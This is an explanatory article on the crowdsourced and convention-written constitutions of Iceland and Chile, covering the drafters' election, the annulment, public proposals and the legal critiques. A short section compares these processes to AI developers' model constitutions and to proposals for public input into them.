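# Crowdsourced and Convention-Written Constitutions in Iceland and Chile, and Their Lessons for AI

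## What is open constitution-making?

Open constitution-making means letting members of the public help write a country's constitution, not just vote on it afterwards. Iceland tried it once, after the financial crash of 2008, and Chile tried it twice, after mass protests in 2019. None of the three drafts became law. Icelandic voters endorsed theirs in 2012, but the parliament, the Althingi, never enacted it. Chilean voters rejected their first draft in 2022 and their second, written by different people under different rules, in 2023.

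| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | Iceland: 950 randomly chosen citizens meet for a day to list the values they want in a constitution; voters elect 25 drafters |
| January 2011 | Iceland: the Supreme Court annuls the election |
| March 2011 | Iceland: the Althingi appoints most of the winners to a Constitutional Council (the Icelandic Council) |
| July 2011 | Iceland: the Council delivers its draft |
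| October 2012 | Iceland: two thirds of voters in a referendum accept the draft as the basis for a constitution |
| Spring 2013 | Iceland: the bill stalls in the Althingi before a general election |
| November 2019 | Chile: party leaders agree to hold a referendum on a new constitution |
| October 2020 | Chile: 78% vote to replace the constitution |
| May 2021 | Chile: voters elect a 155-member Constitutional Convention (the Convention) |
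| September 2022 | Chile: 62% reject the Convention's draft |
| May 2023 | Chile: voters elect a Constitutional Council (the Chilean Council) to complete a draft begun by experts |
| December 2023 | Chile: about 56% reject the second draft |

Small groups wrote most earlier constitutions, often in private. The political scientist Hélène Landemore, in *The Icelandic experience challenges the view that constitutional process must be exclusionary* (2014), notes that the few dozen men who drafted the United States constitution deliberately hid their debates from the public. Public consultation has since become common. According to *Elite fractures, public capture* (2025), 40.3% of the constitutions promulgated between 1974 and 2021 involved some form of consultation. Brazil's 1988 assembly received 72,719 handwritten postcards with suggestions. But consultation is not proof of democracy, since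 a drafting commission of the Cuban Communist Party also gathered more than 10,000 proposals in 2018.

Iceland and Chile went further than asking for suggestions, because political outsiders did much of the drafting. Iceland kept professional politicians out of its Council. In Chile's Convention, only 20 of the 155 members had ever held elected office, according to GIGA (2022), a German research institute.

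### Constituent power and constituted powers

Constituent power is the authority to make a constitution, and democratic theory usually assigns it to the people. Constituted powers are the bodies that an existing constitution creates, such as parliament, government and courts. The distinction took its lasting form in the French Revolution. Loughlin (2017) explains in *On Constituent Power* that the writer Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès argued that a government holds only delegated authority, and that no delegate can alter the terms of its own delegation. On this view, a parliament may pass laws under a constitution but has no right to replace the constitution by itself. Only the nation can do that, and Sieyès wrote that it must be "free from all constraints" when it does (quoted in Kalyvas, *Constituent Power*).

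A nation cannot draft a document itself, and Sieyès accepted that it acts only through representatives. Somebody therefore has to decide how to choose them, when they will meet and what will happen to their text before there is a new constitution to supply the rules. Joseph de Maistre, a conservative opponent of the French Revolution, mocked the people as a sovereign unable to exercise its sovereignty.

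In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the social theorist Jon Elster observed that constituent assemblies, the bodies that write constitutions, rarely create themselves. Usually, one existing institution calls the assembly and another picks its members. The Continental Congress called the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which wrote the United States constitution, and the state legislatures picked its delegates.

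Iceland and Chile both fit the pattern. The Althingi passed the act that set up Iceland's assembly, appointed its members after the Supreme Court annulled their election, and kept the final decision for itself. Chile's Convention was legally created under the constitution it was meant to replace, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship. GIGA counts ten amendments to that text made to permit a new constitution and regulate the Convention's election and work.

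Drafters do not always accept this subordinate role. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster writes that constituent assemblies, once they exist, believe themselves omnipotent, since otherwise they would be just another constituted power. The Philadelphia delegates acted on that belief. Congress had told them to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the states. They wrote a new constitution instead and decided that nine states could approve it, although their instructions called for unanimity. The states accepted this, and if they had not, the Convention would have been a committee that exceeded its instructions.

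Legal theorists disagree about how much the idea of constituent power explains. Hans Kelsen, who wanted a science of law free of politics, held that the question of who authorised the first constitution had no legal answer and that lawyers had to presuppose the constitution was valid. Carl Schmitt took nearly the opposite position, that every constitution rests on a sovereign will. Loughlin also recalls Napoleon's boast of 1804, "I am the constituent power". Because a people can act only through others, others can easily claim to act in its name, which is one reason to look closely at what the public did in each process.

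### Four forms of participation

"Public participation" can mean at least four things, and they give the public very different amounts of power.

Voters can elect the drafters. *Consultation, Deliberation and Decision-Making* (Dziedzic 2020), a guide for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, classes this as indirect participation because the winners do the drafting. An election gives a drafting body a claim to speak for the country, but low turnout weakens that claim. Little more than a third of Iceland's electorate voted in the 2010 election to choose its drafters.

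Citizens can also submit proposals, which the drafters in most processes may use or ignore. A popular initiative is a proposed article that the drafters must consider once enough citizens have signed it. Both of Chile's processes allowed popular initiatives, but the drafters could still vote them down.

Third, the public can comment on drafts. The Icelandic Council published 12 successive versions of its text and took responses through Facebook, Twitter, email and post. Landemore puts the total at about 3,600 comments, which yielded 360 suggestions. Journalists and scholars came to call the result a crowdsourced constitution, though the Council's 25 members wrote it.

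Finally, the public can vote on the finished text. This gives every voter a say, but a crude one, because a voter who likes most of the draft but dislikes one chapter still has to accept or reject all of it.

| | Iceland, 2010–2013 | Chile, 2021–2022 | Chile, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing the drafters | Yes, but the court annulled the election and the Althingi appointed most of the winners | Yes, all 155 members | In part: voters elected the Chilean Council, while Congress appointed the 24-member Expert Commission that wrote the first version |
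| Submitting proposals | Yes, as suggestions only | Yes, including popular initiatives | Yes, including popular initiatives |
| Commenting on drafts | Yes, on 12 successive drafts | Little, compared with Iceland | Yes, on the Expert Commission's version |
| Voting on the finished text | Yes, in an advisory referendum | Yes, in a binding referendum | Yes, in a binding referendum |

Dziedzic classes both proposals and comments as consultation, in which drafters have to listen but need not act on what they hear, or even reply. She distinguishes this from deliberation, in which members of the public study an issue with experts and decision-makers and work towards a shared position. Her example is Ireland's citizens' assemblies, whose randomly chosen members helped break a long political deadlock over abortion, and a referendum followed. Iceland's 2010 National Forum of 950 citizens also used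 random selection, but it lasted only a day, and Landemore notes that it mostly collected opinions rather than having people debate them.

Dziedzic sets out the usual case for public participation, that it makes a constitution more legitimate, gives citizens a sense of owning it, and reveals problems that experts and politicians have missed. She also warns that officials may consult people only as a formality, and that people who have spent months sending in ideas may expect their views to prevail when nobody has promised that they will. Welp is more sceptical. *Three Fallacies Undermining Participatory Constitution Making* (2024) compares Iceland with Chile's first attempt and argues that reformers in both countries expected participation alone to produce legitimacy and neglected political parties and the other ordinary channels of representation. Two cases cannot settle the point, and Welp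 does not offer this as the only explanation. But neither draft was adopted, which shows that an open process is not enough by itself to get a constitution adopted.

### Limits on the drafters

Every drafting body works within limits, which Elster's 1995 essay sorts by when they apply. An upstream constraint is set before the body starts work. Chile's Convention, for example, could adopt a text only by a two-thirds majority. A downstream constraint arises when someone else must approve the finished draft. In 1789, the French king claimed a veto over the constitution that the National Assembly was writing, and he was certain to use it unless the text gave him a veto over future laws.

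The two overlap in practice, as Elster concedes, because the institution that sets up an assembly often decides who will approve its work. Formal rules can also fail to show whose approval matters. In *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making*, Ginsburg and Bisarya describe how Kosovo's elected assembly formally had to adopt the country's constitution, but the approval that counted came from foreign governments and organisations. How far such limits decide a draft's fate is disputed.

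Ratification turns a draft into law. Parliament can ratify a draft, voters can do so in a referendum, or both can in turn. In the United States, special state conventions ratified the constitution of 1787. In South Africa in the 1990s, if the assembly could not reach a two-thirds majority, a draft with simple majority support could go to a referendum.

Referendums can be binding or advisory. The result of a binding referendum takes effect whatever the legislature thinks of it, as in Chile in 2022, when the "no" vote left the old constitution in place. After an advisory referendum, the legislature is legally free to do as it likes, as the Althingi was after Iceland's vote in 2012. Dziedzic treats an advisory vote as a kind of consultation, but adds that it may carry so much political weight that it amounts to a decision. Iceland's vote did not carry that much weight. Under the existing constitution,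 the draft still needed the approval of the sitting Althingi and then of the next one, after a general election, and the sitting Althingi did not approve it.

### Model constitutions

Some AI developers now write documents that they also call constitutions. A model constitution sets out the values and rules that a developer trains an AI model to follow. The best-known example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude and is the company's final authority on them.

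Developers use such a document during training. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original version of the method. First, a model revises its own answers using passages from the constitution, and the developer trains it on the revised answers. Then an AI system compares answers against the constitution, and the model learns from its verdicts instead of human ratings. A written constitution at least gives outsiders a text to read and dispute, while developers who rely on human ratings alone never have to state the values they are training for.

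The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, grants that Anthropic is open about its intentions, but argues that openness is no substitute for authorisation by the people the rules affect. He wants the public to help draft the rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) develops the same idea as "public constitutional AI", in which a community adopts the rules in public, publishes them with reasons and amends them by public procedures. A few developers, including Anthropic, have already experimented with gathering public input.

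Anyone who tries this faces Sieyès's problem again. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure has to decide who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participant can authorise those choices. A developer that asks the public for a constitution is in much the same position as the Althingi, since it convenes the drafters and then decides whether to use what they have written. The comparison has limits, because a company is not a state and its users are not an electorate. But national constitutions provide a record of large public drafting efforts carried through to a final decision, which the AI experiments do not yet have.

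### Two ways to fail

That record contains two distinct failures. In Iceland, citizens helped shape the draft and two thirds of those who voted endorsed it, but parliament, which had the power to enact it, did not. An AI developer would fail in the same way if it collected a constitution from the public and then trained its model on something else.

In Chile, the wider public rejected a constitution that other members of the public had drafted on its behalf. The Convention was unusually representative on paper, with 78 men and 77 women, and 17 of its seats reserved for Indigenous candidates. Yet in a July 2022 survey reported by GIGA, 59% of Chileans said its composition did not reflect the country's diversity well. Two months later, the Convention's draft won a majority in only 8 of Chile's 346 municipalities.

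## How was Iceland's 2011 draft written?

Three Icelandic banks failed in October 2008, and the currency and the economy collapsed with them. Crowds gathered in central Reykjavík, banging pots and pans, to demand that the government and the head of the central bank resign. Some also wanted a new constitution. The existing one dated from 1944, when Iceland left the Danish crown and became a republic. It was largely a text the Danish king had brought in 1874, with a president in place of the king. Gylfason (2017) recalls in *The Anatomy of Constitution Making* that party leaders called the 1944 text provisional and promised to overhaul it within two years, but committees of politicians failed for six decades to agree on how. Gylfason, an economist, is an insider who later won the most first-choice votes in the election of drafters.

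The government resigned in early 2009. Its successor, a minority coalition of Social Democrats and Left-Greens, depended on the Progressive Party, which demanded an elected constitutional assembly in return for its support. The new prime minister, Jóhanna Sigurðardóttir, already supported the idea and had proposed such an assembly twice in the 1990s. The conservative Independence Party, which had led the fallen government, blocked the first bill. As Sigbjörnsson recounts in *Coproducing the Social Contract without Rethinking the Governance System*, the Althingi passed the act in June 2010 by 39 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions.

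### The forums and the experts

In the autumn of 2009, a group of volunteers organised a National Forum at which more than 1,200 people discussed what kind of society Iceland should build after the crash. Participants named honesty, respect and justice among their top values. The forum produced no constitutional proposals, but the Althingi used it as a model for a second forum, which members added to the bill during debate.

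The Althingi also elected a seven-member Constitutional Committee, chaired by the physiologist Guðrún Pétursdóttir, to prepare for the drafting. The committee ran the second forum and compiled a 700-page dossier for the drafters. The dossier explained the existing constitution, summarised several foreign ones and set out options for change.

The second forum, a one-day meeting of 950 randomly chosen citizens, took place on 6 November 2010. Participants sat in groups of nine, each with a neutral discussion leader. After naming their values, they discussed the constitution's contents and voted on which points mattered most and which were new. Each group finished by writing a sentence or a paragraph, and the committee sorted the results under eight themes.

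Much of this was too general to guide a drafter, such as the wish that the constitution rest on moral values. But the forum also wanted natural resources to be public property, every vote to carry equal weight, ministers to give up their seats in parliament, and parliament to have fewer members.

### The election

Voters chose the drafters three weeks later, on 27 November. The Althingi's *Act on a Constitutional Assembly* barred the president, ministers, members of parliament and their alternates from standing. Almost anyone else could run with 30 signatures, and 522 people did. Helgason, a mathematician who won a seat, found in *Greining á úrslitum kosningar til stjórnlagaþings 27. nóvember 2010* that 70% of the candidates were men and that disproportionately many came from Reykjavík.

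The whole country formed a single constituency, and voters ranked individuals instead of choosing a party. Because 522 names would not fit on a ballot paper, each candidate had a code number. Gilmour (2010), who later observed the count for the ministry, described a ballot with 25 lines on which voters wrote candidates' codes in order of preference, filling in as many lines as they liked.

Officials counted the ballots by the single transferable vote, which moves a vote to the voter's next choice when the first choice has votes to spare or is eliminated. A candidate who reached a set quota of votes was sure of a seat. The Act set the quota by dividing the number of valid ballots by 26, one more than the number of seats, and rounding up, so 82,335 valid ballots gave a quota of 3,167. Gylfason had 7,192 first choices, so he won a seat at once with 4,025 votes to spare. Each of his ballots then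 moved to the next candidate on it, counting as about 56% of a vote. When no remaining candidate had reached the quota, officials eliminated the one with the fewest votes and transferred those ballots to the next choices on them.

Many ballots ran out of names before the count ended. According to the electoral commission's figures in *Ákvörðun Hæstaréttar* (2011), the Supreme Court decision that annulled the election, only 11 of the 25 winners reached the quota. The other 14 took the remaining seats because they were the last candidates left, which the Act allowed. The last of them was about 36 votes ahead of the runner-up.

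According to the University of Iceland's *Constitutional Assembly elections*, 83,531 people voted, or 35.95% of the electorate, compared with 85% in the 2009 parliamentary election. They elected 15 men and 10 women, including doctors, professors, journalists, a farmer, a priest and a trade union leader. Sigbjörnsson notes that more than half were already well known from the media, so they were not quite ordinary citizens.

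### The annulment

Three voters complained to the Supreme Court, and on 25 January 2011 it declared the election void. It upheld objections to five parts of the procedure and called two of the flaws serious: the ballots were numbered, and nobody represented the candidates at the count.

| What happened | The Court's objection | The reply from officials or winners |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots carried consecutive numbers | Polling staff often list voters in the order they arrive, so someone could match names to ballots | Staff did not record which ballot each voter received |
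| Some polling stations used cardboard screens 60 cm high instead of booths | A person standing behind a voter could see the ballot | The code numbers made it hard to tell whom a voter had chosen |
| Voters could not fold their ballots | The general election law requires folding, to protect secrecy | Ballots went face down into a closed chute |
| The ballot boxes had no locks | Anyone could easily take them apart and reach the ballots | Tabs and security stickers held them shut |
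| The count took place behind closed doors, with nobody there to represent the candidates | The law required an open count, and officials had to interpret the handwriting on 13–15% of ballots | The public could watch through windows, and two agents for each candidate would have meant 1,044 people |

Two of the six judges dissented about folding, the only dissent the decision records. The judges weighed the flaws together and concluded that they had to annul the election, though they did not find that anyone had cheated or that the flaws had changed the result. They cited a 1994 case in which the Court had annulled a vote on a municipal merger because the writing showed through the folded ballot paper.

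Gylfason calls the ruling politically motivated and unlawful. He writes that the complainants had formal ties to the Independence Party, that the party had appointed five of the six judges, and that nobody had claimed the flaws could have affected the outcome. Another winner, Gísli Tryggvason, told the Court that breaking the secrecy of the vote would have required someone at a polling station to conspire with someone at the count.

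The Althingi committee report *Nefndarálit um till. til þál. um skipun stjórnlagaráðs* (2011) includes a defense of the Court's reasoning by constitutional lawyers who advised the Althingi. They said Icelandic courts ask whether a flaw is of a kind that could affect a result. They argued that a breach of secrecy is such a flaw because people who think they may be watched do not vote freely. Critics in the Althingi blamed the governing parties for passing a defective law and ignoring election experts.

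Gylfason's legal argument is weaker than he makes it sound. He relies on an article of the Act that lets voters challenge an election that is "for other reasons unlawful". The article does not itself require proof that the result changed, although it also brings in parts of the general election law. There is reason for suspicion because of who appointed the judges, but that does not prove a motive, and officials did depart from the election rules. It is harder to say whether these flaws justified discarding more than 83,000 ballots, since nobody identified a voter who had voted differently because of them.

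### The appointment of the Council

The government chose to appoint the people who had won the election instead of holding another one or abandoning the project. In March 2011 the Althingi voted 30 to 21, with 7 abstentions, to offer the winners seats on a Constitutional Council. One declined, and the next candidate in line took the seat.

The committee majority that recommended appointing the election's winners argued that they had clearly been the voters' favourites, whatever the faults of the procedure, and that starting again would waste time and money. Opponents replied that appointing them would circumvent the Court's ruling. The majority answered that the judges had ruled on how officials ran an election, and had not limited parliament's power to appoint advisers.

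But the majority also conceded that the drafters no longer had a mandate from the nation, only one from the Althingi, which voters had elected. This made little legal difference, because the original assembly would also have been advisory. It mattered more politically, because opponents could now say that the drafters had not been validly elected, and they kept saying so until the bill failed.

### Four months of drafting

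The Icelandic Council worked from April to the end of July 2011 and chose Salvör Nordal, who ran the University of Iceland's ethics institute, to chair it. In its first week it decided to write a new constitution instead of amending the old one, though it kept several of the 1944 articles unchanged.

Council members divided into three committees. One covered basic values, human rights and natural resources; another covered the president, parliament and government; and the third covered elections, referendums, the courts and foreign policy. Each committee presented its proposals to the rest of the Council, then at a public meeting, and then on the website. Members revised the text in response to comments from each other, academics and the public, and the full Council worked through the combined draft in the later weeks.

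The public could follow nearly all of the drafting. The Council published its successive drafts, agendas and minutes, and streamed its weekly meetings. Anyone could comment under their own name, and members often replied, sometimes at length.

Readers could respond mainly by submitting formal proposals through the website or by commenting on social media. According to nordics.info's *Iceland's Constitutional Revision and the "New Constitution"*, they submitted 323 proposals, which the committees had to discuss. They also left about 6,000 social media comments, more than the 3,600 Landemore counts across several channels. The Council had no procedure for handling social media comments, so a good idea on Facebook went further only if a member took it up.

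The Council's 25 members decided what entered the text. The forum's conclusions did not bind them, the seven experts had no veto, and commenters had no vote. The Council avoided openly consulting members of parliament, although some Council members had private contacts there. Gylfason recalls one Council member telling colleagues that the prime minister thought a unanimous vote would help the government get the bill through.

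In the last week of July 2011, the Constitutional Council voted on each article separately, passing most of them without opposition, and then adopted the whole draft by 25 votes to 0. It delivered the text to the Althingi on 29 July.

### What the draft contained

The draft had 114 articles, compared with 81 in the existing constitution. Its preamble, in the translation published by the Constitute Project as *Iceland 2011* (2011), speaks of "a just society with equal opportunities for everyone". The main changes were these:

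- **Natural resources.** Resources not already in private hands would belong to the nation permanently, and nobody could exploit them without paying the full price. This mattered most for fishing, because Gylfason reports that boat owners were keeping about 90% of the value of access to Icelandic waters.
- **Votes.** Every vote would carry the same weight. Under the existing system, some rural votes counted for almost twice as much as votes in the Reykjavík area. Voters could also choose individual candidates.
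- **Referendums.** A set share of voters could demand a referendum on a law or put a matter before the Althingi. Constitutional amendments would normally need a referendum as well.
- **Freedom of information.** Public authorities would have wider duties to release information, including on the state of the environment, and the constitution would protect the media.
- **Checks on government.** Ministers would give up their seats in parliament and could hold the same post for no more than eight years. The president could serve three terms. Judicial appointments would need the approval of the president or two thirds of the Althingi.

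The University of Iceland's *The Constitutional Council (2011)* reports that the draft also required a motion of no confidence to name a new prime minister. Despite these changes, Iceland would have remained a parliamentary democracy, and according to nordics.info, the draft was not a radical departure from the 1944 constitution.

### How much came from the crowd?

The evidence suggests that the public neither wrote the draft nor supplied most of its ideas, although the word "crowdsourced" implies one or the other. Sigbjörnsson found that many points raised in public comments appeared in the draft, but he could not tell whether the Council took them from the comments, because it also had the forum's results and the experts' dossier. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect of the formal proposals.

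There is stronger evidence that the forum shaped the draft's general direction, since the two agree on most of the large questions. Gylfason says the Council departed from the forum's conclusions only once, by keeping 63 seats in parliament when the forum wanted fewer. But according to Sigbjörnsson's summary, the forum also wanted voters alone to decide constitutional amendments, while the draft gave the Althingi a part as well.

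Agreement between the forum and the draft does not show that the forum caused the result. A newspaper polled 23 of the 25 winners of the annulled election and found that 20 favoured equal votes and 22 favoured national ownership of natural resources. Parties had fought over the weight of rural votes since at least 1942, and the Social Democrats had wanted public ownership of resources written into the constitution since the 1980s. The Act of June 2010 put elections, referendums and natural resources on the drafters' agenda five months before the forum met.

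The experts influenced the draft through the options in their dossier, and the Council also borrowed from foreign constitutions. Academics later complained that the Council had drawn on so many sources that the text might not be legally coherent. Nobody can neatly attribute each of the 114 articles to one contributor, but the Council decided the wording and made the final choices.

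## How much did the public change Iceland's draft?

In *Does Public Participation Really Matter?*, the political scientist Alexander Hudson (2017) tried to measure the public's effect by checking whether the Icelandic Council changed its draft after people asked it to. He found that 29 of 311 proposals, or 9.3%, led to a change. Most of the 29 concerned rights, and very few concerned elections or how government works. Hudson considers 9.3% a high rate, almost certainly higher than in any other country, though he acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure where there are tens of thousands of proposals.

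### Matching proposals to changes

Hudson excluded proposals that came from foreigners or only complimented the Council, which reduced the 323 formal proposals to 311. He read these in machine translation, with a dictionary, and sorted them by topic. He used software to highlight every wording change between successive published drafts, and looked for proposals that had asked for those changes. He counted a proposal as successful if it made a specific demand or complaint and a later draft met it. The Council never adopted a proposer's exact words.

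Hudson likens this to a "smoking gun" test in process tracing, a method of working out causes within a single case. A smoking gun in a suspect's hand is strong evidence of guilt, but its absence doesn't prove innocence. Similarly, a match between a public demand and a later change to the draft is evidence that the public had an effect, but the public may also have influenced the Council in ways that left no match.

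His clearest example is the right to internet access. On 21 June 2011, Þórlaug Ágústsdóttir posted a proposal about free access to information and its importance to democracy. She cited a United Nations report from a month earlier that described internet access as a human right. Three days later, the Council added a right of access to its draft. On the day that draft appeared, Svavar Kjarrval Lúthersson wrote that he supported the new right but thought access should be uncensored. The draft of 12 July changed the wording to "unrestricted access".

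The second change is better evidence of public influence than the first. Council members could have come across the UN report on their own, but "unrestricted" was a response to a comment on wording they had only just published.

Some of the other matches are weaker. In April 2011 a participant asked the Council to stop ministers from voting as members of parliament, and an early draft did so, but the National Forum had already asked for much the same thing. Hudson argues that the proposals probably caused the changes, since parties and interest groups stayed away from the drafting and left few other influences on the Council. He overlooks the Council's other sources, such as the forum and the experts' dossier. His list also counts two changes twice, because two proposals were for a ban on conscription and two were for a lower signature threshold for citizens' initiatives. The 29 successful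 proposals therefore correspond to 27 different changes.

Hudson showed the list to several Council members. They could not remember every item but thought it a reasonable account, and none of them pointed to a false match. Hudson notes that they had an interest in appearing to have listened. One participant would not take full credit for a change that Hudson had traced to that participant's proposal.

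The true effect could also be larger than 9.3%, because Hudson did not try to trace the thousands of shorter comments or any public influence on what the Council discussed. The figure is the share of proposals that succeeded, not the share of the constitution that the public wrote. One of the changes cut the signature threshold from 15% of voters to 10%, while another only deleted the phrase "ever expanding" from a passage on human rights.

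### Why rights changed more than institutions

Many proposals covered several topics. Hudson split these up, which gave him 404 entries, and his counts produce very different success rates:

| Topic | Entries | Matched to a change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 133 | 19 | 14% |
| Elections, parliament, government and courts | 168 | 3 | 2% |
| Referendums and citizens' initiatives | 23 | 4 | 17% |
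| Cultural issues | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Oversight bodies and constitutional amendment | 23 | 0 | 0% |

People wrote most often about two institutions, parliament and the electoral system, but Hudson could match only one entry on each to a change in the draft. In one of his statistical models, a proposal about rights was about 16 percentage points more likely to succeed than one about institutions. The gap falls to about 10 points in a fuller model that also accounts for when people posted.

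Hudson's explanation is that drafters can usually add a right, such as protection for another group in the equality clause, without changing the rest of the text. Changing the number of electoral districts is harder because it shifts power between the countryside and Reykjavík, and drafters may have to rewrite several other articles. They are also likely to receive contradictory proposals. The success of proposals on referendums fits this explanation less well, but four cases are too few to conclude much.

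Organised groups did no better than individuals. Hudson had expected them to, since they have more expertise and can claim to speak for more people. Proposals that drew more comments from Council members succeeded more often, but members may have commented on ideas they already liked.

### Who took part and how they argued

Only 204 people wrote the 311 proposals. The nine most active, all men, wrote 24% of the proposals, and about three quarters of the 204 were male. Hudson cites an estimate that 80% of participants were between 40 and 65 years old.

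Participation was still high by the standards of other countries. Hudson calculates that the Council received about 130 proposals for every 100,000 registered voters. The rate was 88 for Brazil's 1988 constitution and 67 for South Africa's 1996 constitution, although people there could not fill in a form on a website. These rates count proposals, so a few prolific authors can raise them, and fewer than one Icelandic voter in a thousand wrote a proposal.

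The participants also cared more than most Icelanders about subjects such as free speech and the internet, according to Katrín Oddsdóttir, a member of the Council. The right to internet access may therefore reflect the interests of people who were online more than the wishes of the country. Ólafsson and the Council's former chair, Nordal, argue in *The Paradoxes of Crowdsourcing* that it may be a mistake to think of crowdsourcing as just opening electronic channels, and that institutions have to go out and encourage people to take part.

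Each proposal on the website had a comment thread. Popescu and Loveland, in *Judging Deliberation*, collected all 311 threads and found that 145 had two comments or fewer. They studied the three longest in detail, two about religion and one about housing, to see whether people were reasoning with each other.

In these three threads, 97% of comments responded to an earlier participant, and 39% contained an argument. Disagreement was more common than agreement (49% of comments versus 15%), and 18% of comments were personal attacks. The housing thread was calmer and more practical. People there asked for information about twice as often as in the thread on whether Iceland was a Christian nation, and the share of inflammatory comments was less than half as large.

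Popescu and Loveland also scored each thread for deliberation, based on the average number of posts per participant and the share of comments that replied to earlier ones. The thread on the national church scored highest, but it also had the highest rate of personal attacks, at 24%. A high score means that participants kept posting and replying, but they may not have reasoned well.

Popescu and Loveland judge the debate generally effective, and give some of the credit to moderation, real names and clear starting topics. But they based this judgment on the threads that looked most likely to contain a real discussion, and most of the others contained hardly any. They also accept that the Council's members decided many issues by themselves. Hudson found that the number of public comments on a proposal made no difference to its chances of success. The national church attracted more comments than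 any other topic, and the draft left the church's status to ordinary law.

### Political parties and public influence

In his dissertation, *The impact of public participation in constitution making*, Hudson argues that the public usually has little effect on a constitution's text, and that the strength of political parties largely determines how much. Strong parties leave drafters little room to use outside suggestions. Where parties are weak or absent, drafters are more exposed to pressure groups and depend more on them for information. Hudson compared three countries to test this:

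| | South Africa | Brazil | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties in the drafting body | Strong | Weak | None |
| Proposals from the public | 15,292 | 72,719 | 311 |
| Effect on the text | Negligible | Scattered | High |

The results fit the theory, but three countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Iceland's 25 drafters could read and discuss every proposal they received, which no assembly could do with Brazil's 72,719. Hudson's interviews also suggest a motive that had little to do with parties. After the Supreme Court annulled their election, Council members worried about their legitimacy and believed that using the public's ideas would strengthen it. One member told Hudson, "There was really no cost in considering sensible suggestions."

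Hudson later expanded the work into a book, *The Veil of Participation*, which adds a statistical comparison across more countries. He explains in *Author Interview* that the theory challenges the usual advice on designing these processes, which treats public participation as a central goal and pays less attention to parties.

The theory implies that a consultation can increase support for a constitution even if the drafters change nothing, because most people who send in a proposal cannot tell whether anybody used it. It also leads Hudson to suspect that keeping parties out makes a draft harder to pass, because no party has a stake in it. Iceland is consistent with this, but it is his only case of drafting without parties.

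### Was the Council's text better than the experts'?

Hudson compared the Council's drafts with each other. Landemore (2020), in *When public participation matters*, compared the finished text with the two complete sample constitutions in the seven experts' dossier. She calls this a quasi-natural experiment, meaning that events happened to produce a comparison a researcher might have wanted to set up. She concludes that the Council's text was "marginally but significantly better" on some crucial points.

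Landemore's most detailed comparison, *Inclusive Constitution-Making and Religious Rights*, covers only religion. She found the Council's treatment slightly more sophisticated and more liberal than the experts', and attributed this to the more open process. Hudson's list offers some support for her explanation. After a proposal in April, the Council moved the articles on religion into the human rights chapter and protected a wider range of organisations. After another in July, it removed a promise of government protection for religious groups.

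But the comparison covers only three texts, and the same seven people wrote two of them. The Council also started with the experts' drafts, so it could keep what worked and improve the rest. It had more members, it had the public's comments, and its members had run for election on their ideas. Any of these could explain a small improvement, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

"Better" is also open to dispute, since a religious conservative would not count a more liberal text as an improvement. Equality by Lot's *Landemore* (2021), a post on a blog that favours choosing political bodies by lottery, objects more broadly to how Landemore assesses the whole draft in her book *Open Democracy*, where she credits it with protecting many rights and expressing democratic ideals. The post calls such criteria formal and arbitrary, and objects that experts defined them. It argues that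 if the aim is expert approval, experts might as well write the constitution. The objection about experts is the weaker of the two, because it is reasonable to ask whether amateurs can write something specialists find sound, and many specialists thought these amateurs had not.

### The lawyers' objections

In November 2012, the Althingi asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for an opinion. A group of legal experts had already revised the Constitutional Council's draft, so the Commission reviewed the revised bill.

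The Venice Commission praised the effort to involve citizens but criticised much of the result. *Iceland* (2013), which gives the conclusions of the Commission's opinion, describes numerous provisions as too vague and broad. The Commission found the relations between parliament, government and president complicated and inconsistent, and the rules for referendums too complicated. Overall, it saw a risk of "political blockage and instability".

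The Venice Commission's *Draft Opinion on the Draft New Constitution of Iceland* (2013) criticizes the bill's rights chapter for grouping three kinds of rights without clearly distinguishing them: traditional liberties, social and economic rights, and collective guarantees such as the protection of nature. A court can order the police to release a prisoner, but it is less obvious what it should do for someone who claims that the state has failed to protect the environment. The bill did not make clear which of the newer rights a person could enforce in court. The Commission feared that the public would read these rights as promises of high living standards and be disappointed.

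The Commission had little time and only excerpts of the bill's explanatory notes in English, and it said its opinion was not an in-depth study. But Icelandic scholars had similar doubts. The legal scholar Björg Thorarensen considers it a great achievement that people with little or no legislative experience produced a complete constitution in the time they had. She argues, though, that the Althingi still needed to improve the draft's quality and test whether the new institutions would work together.

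The online public was not to blame for most of this. Hudson matched only three of the 168 entries on elections and the branches of government to a change in the draft, so the complicated relations between president, government and parliament came from elsewhere. The public had more influence on referendums and rights, which the Commission also criticised. Some successful proposals were quite precise, such as one asking for a speedy trial for asylum seekers. Others added to the collective guarantees, including protection for animals and for the environmental interests of future generations.

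Ólafsson (2025), in *Constitutional Reform Revisited*, puts more of the blame on how the Council worked. He argues that revising successive drafts made it easy to take in suggestions but gave members no good way to settle deeper disagreements. When they differed over whether to amend the 1944 constitution or replace it, they ended up debating whether a working document should show the old text in one column beside an empty one. He sees the same habit in the final week, when members kept a redundant phrase about cultural treasures, apparently to avoid conflict.

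Ólafsson also thinks parts of the draft were too prescriptive. This is compatible with the Commission's complaint about vagueness, because the two criticisms concern different articles. His main example is the rule that anyone using the nation's natural resources must pay the full price, which could prevent a future government from charging less for good social reasons. Outside reviewers were less troubled by general wording. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, who study constitutions around the world, found the draft relatively general, and by their measure less detailed than the United States constitution, which has lasted more than two centuries. They also found it one of the most inclusive in history in involving citizens in decisions.

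Members who supported the stricter wording replied that politicians could not be trusted to fill in the gaps, and that the constitution itself had to rule out abuses. Ólafsson answers that a determined government can find a pretext for getting around almost any wording. The members also sometimes disagreed about what their text meant. When Iceland's president told the Althingi that the draft would greatly increase his powers, one Council member said on the radio that he had misread it, and another said he had read it correctly.

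Hudson found that members also disagreed about how finished the text was supposed to be. Some expected the Althingi to approve it as it stood, while others had always assumed that parliament would make significant changes. The second group saw the lawyers' objections as a list of things for the Althingi to fix.

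## Why was Iceland's draft never enacted?

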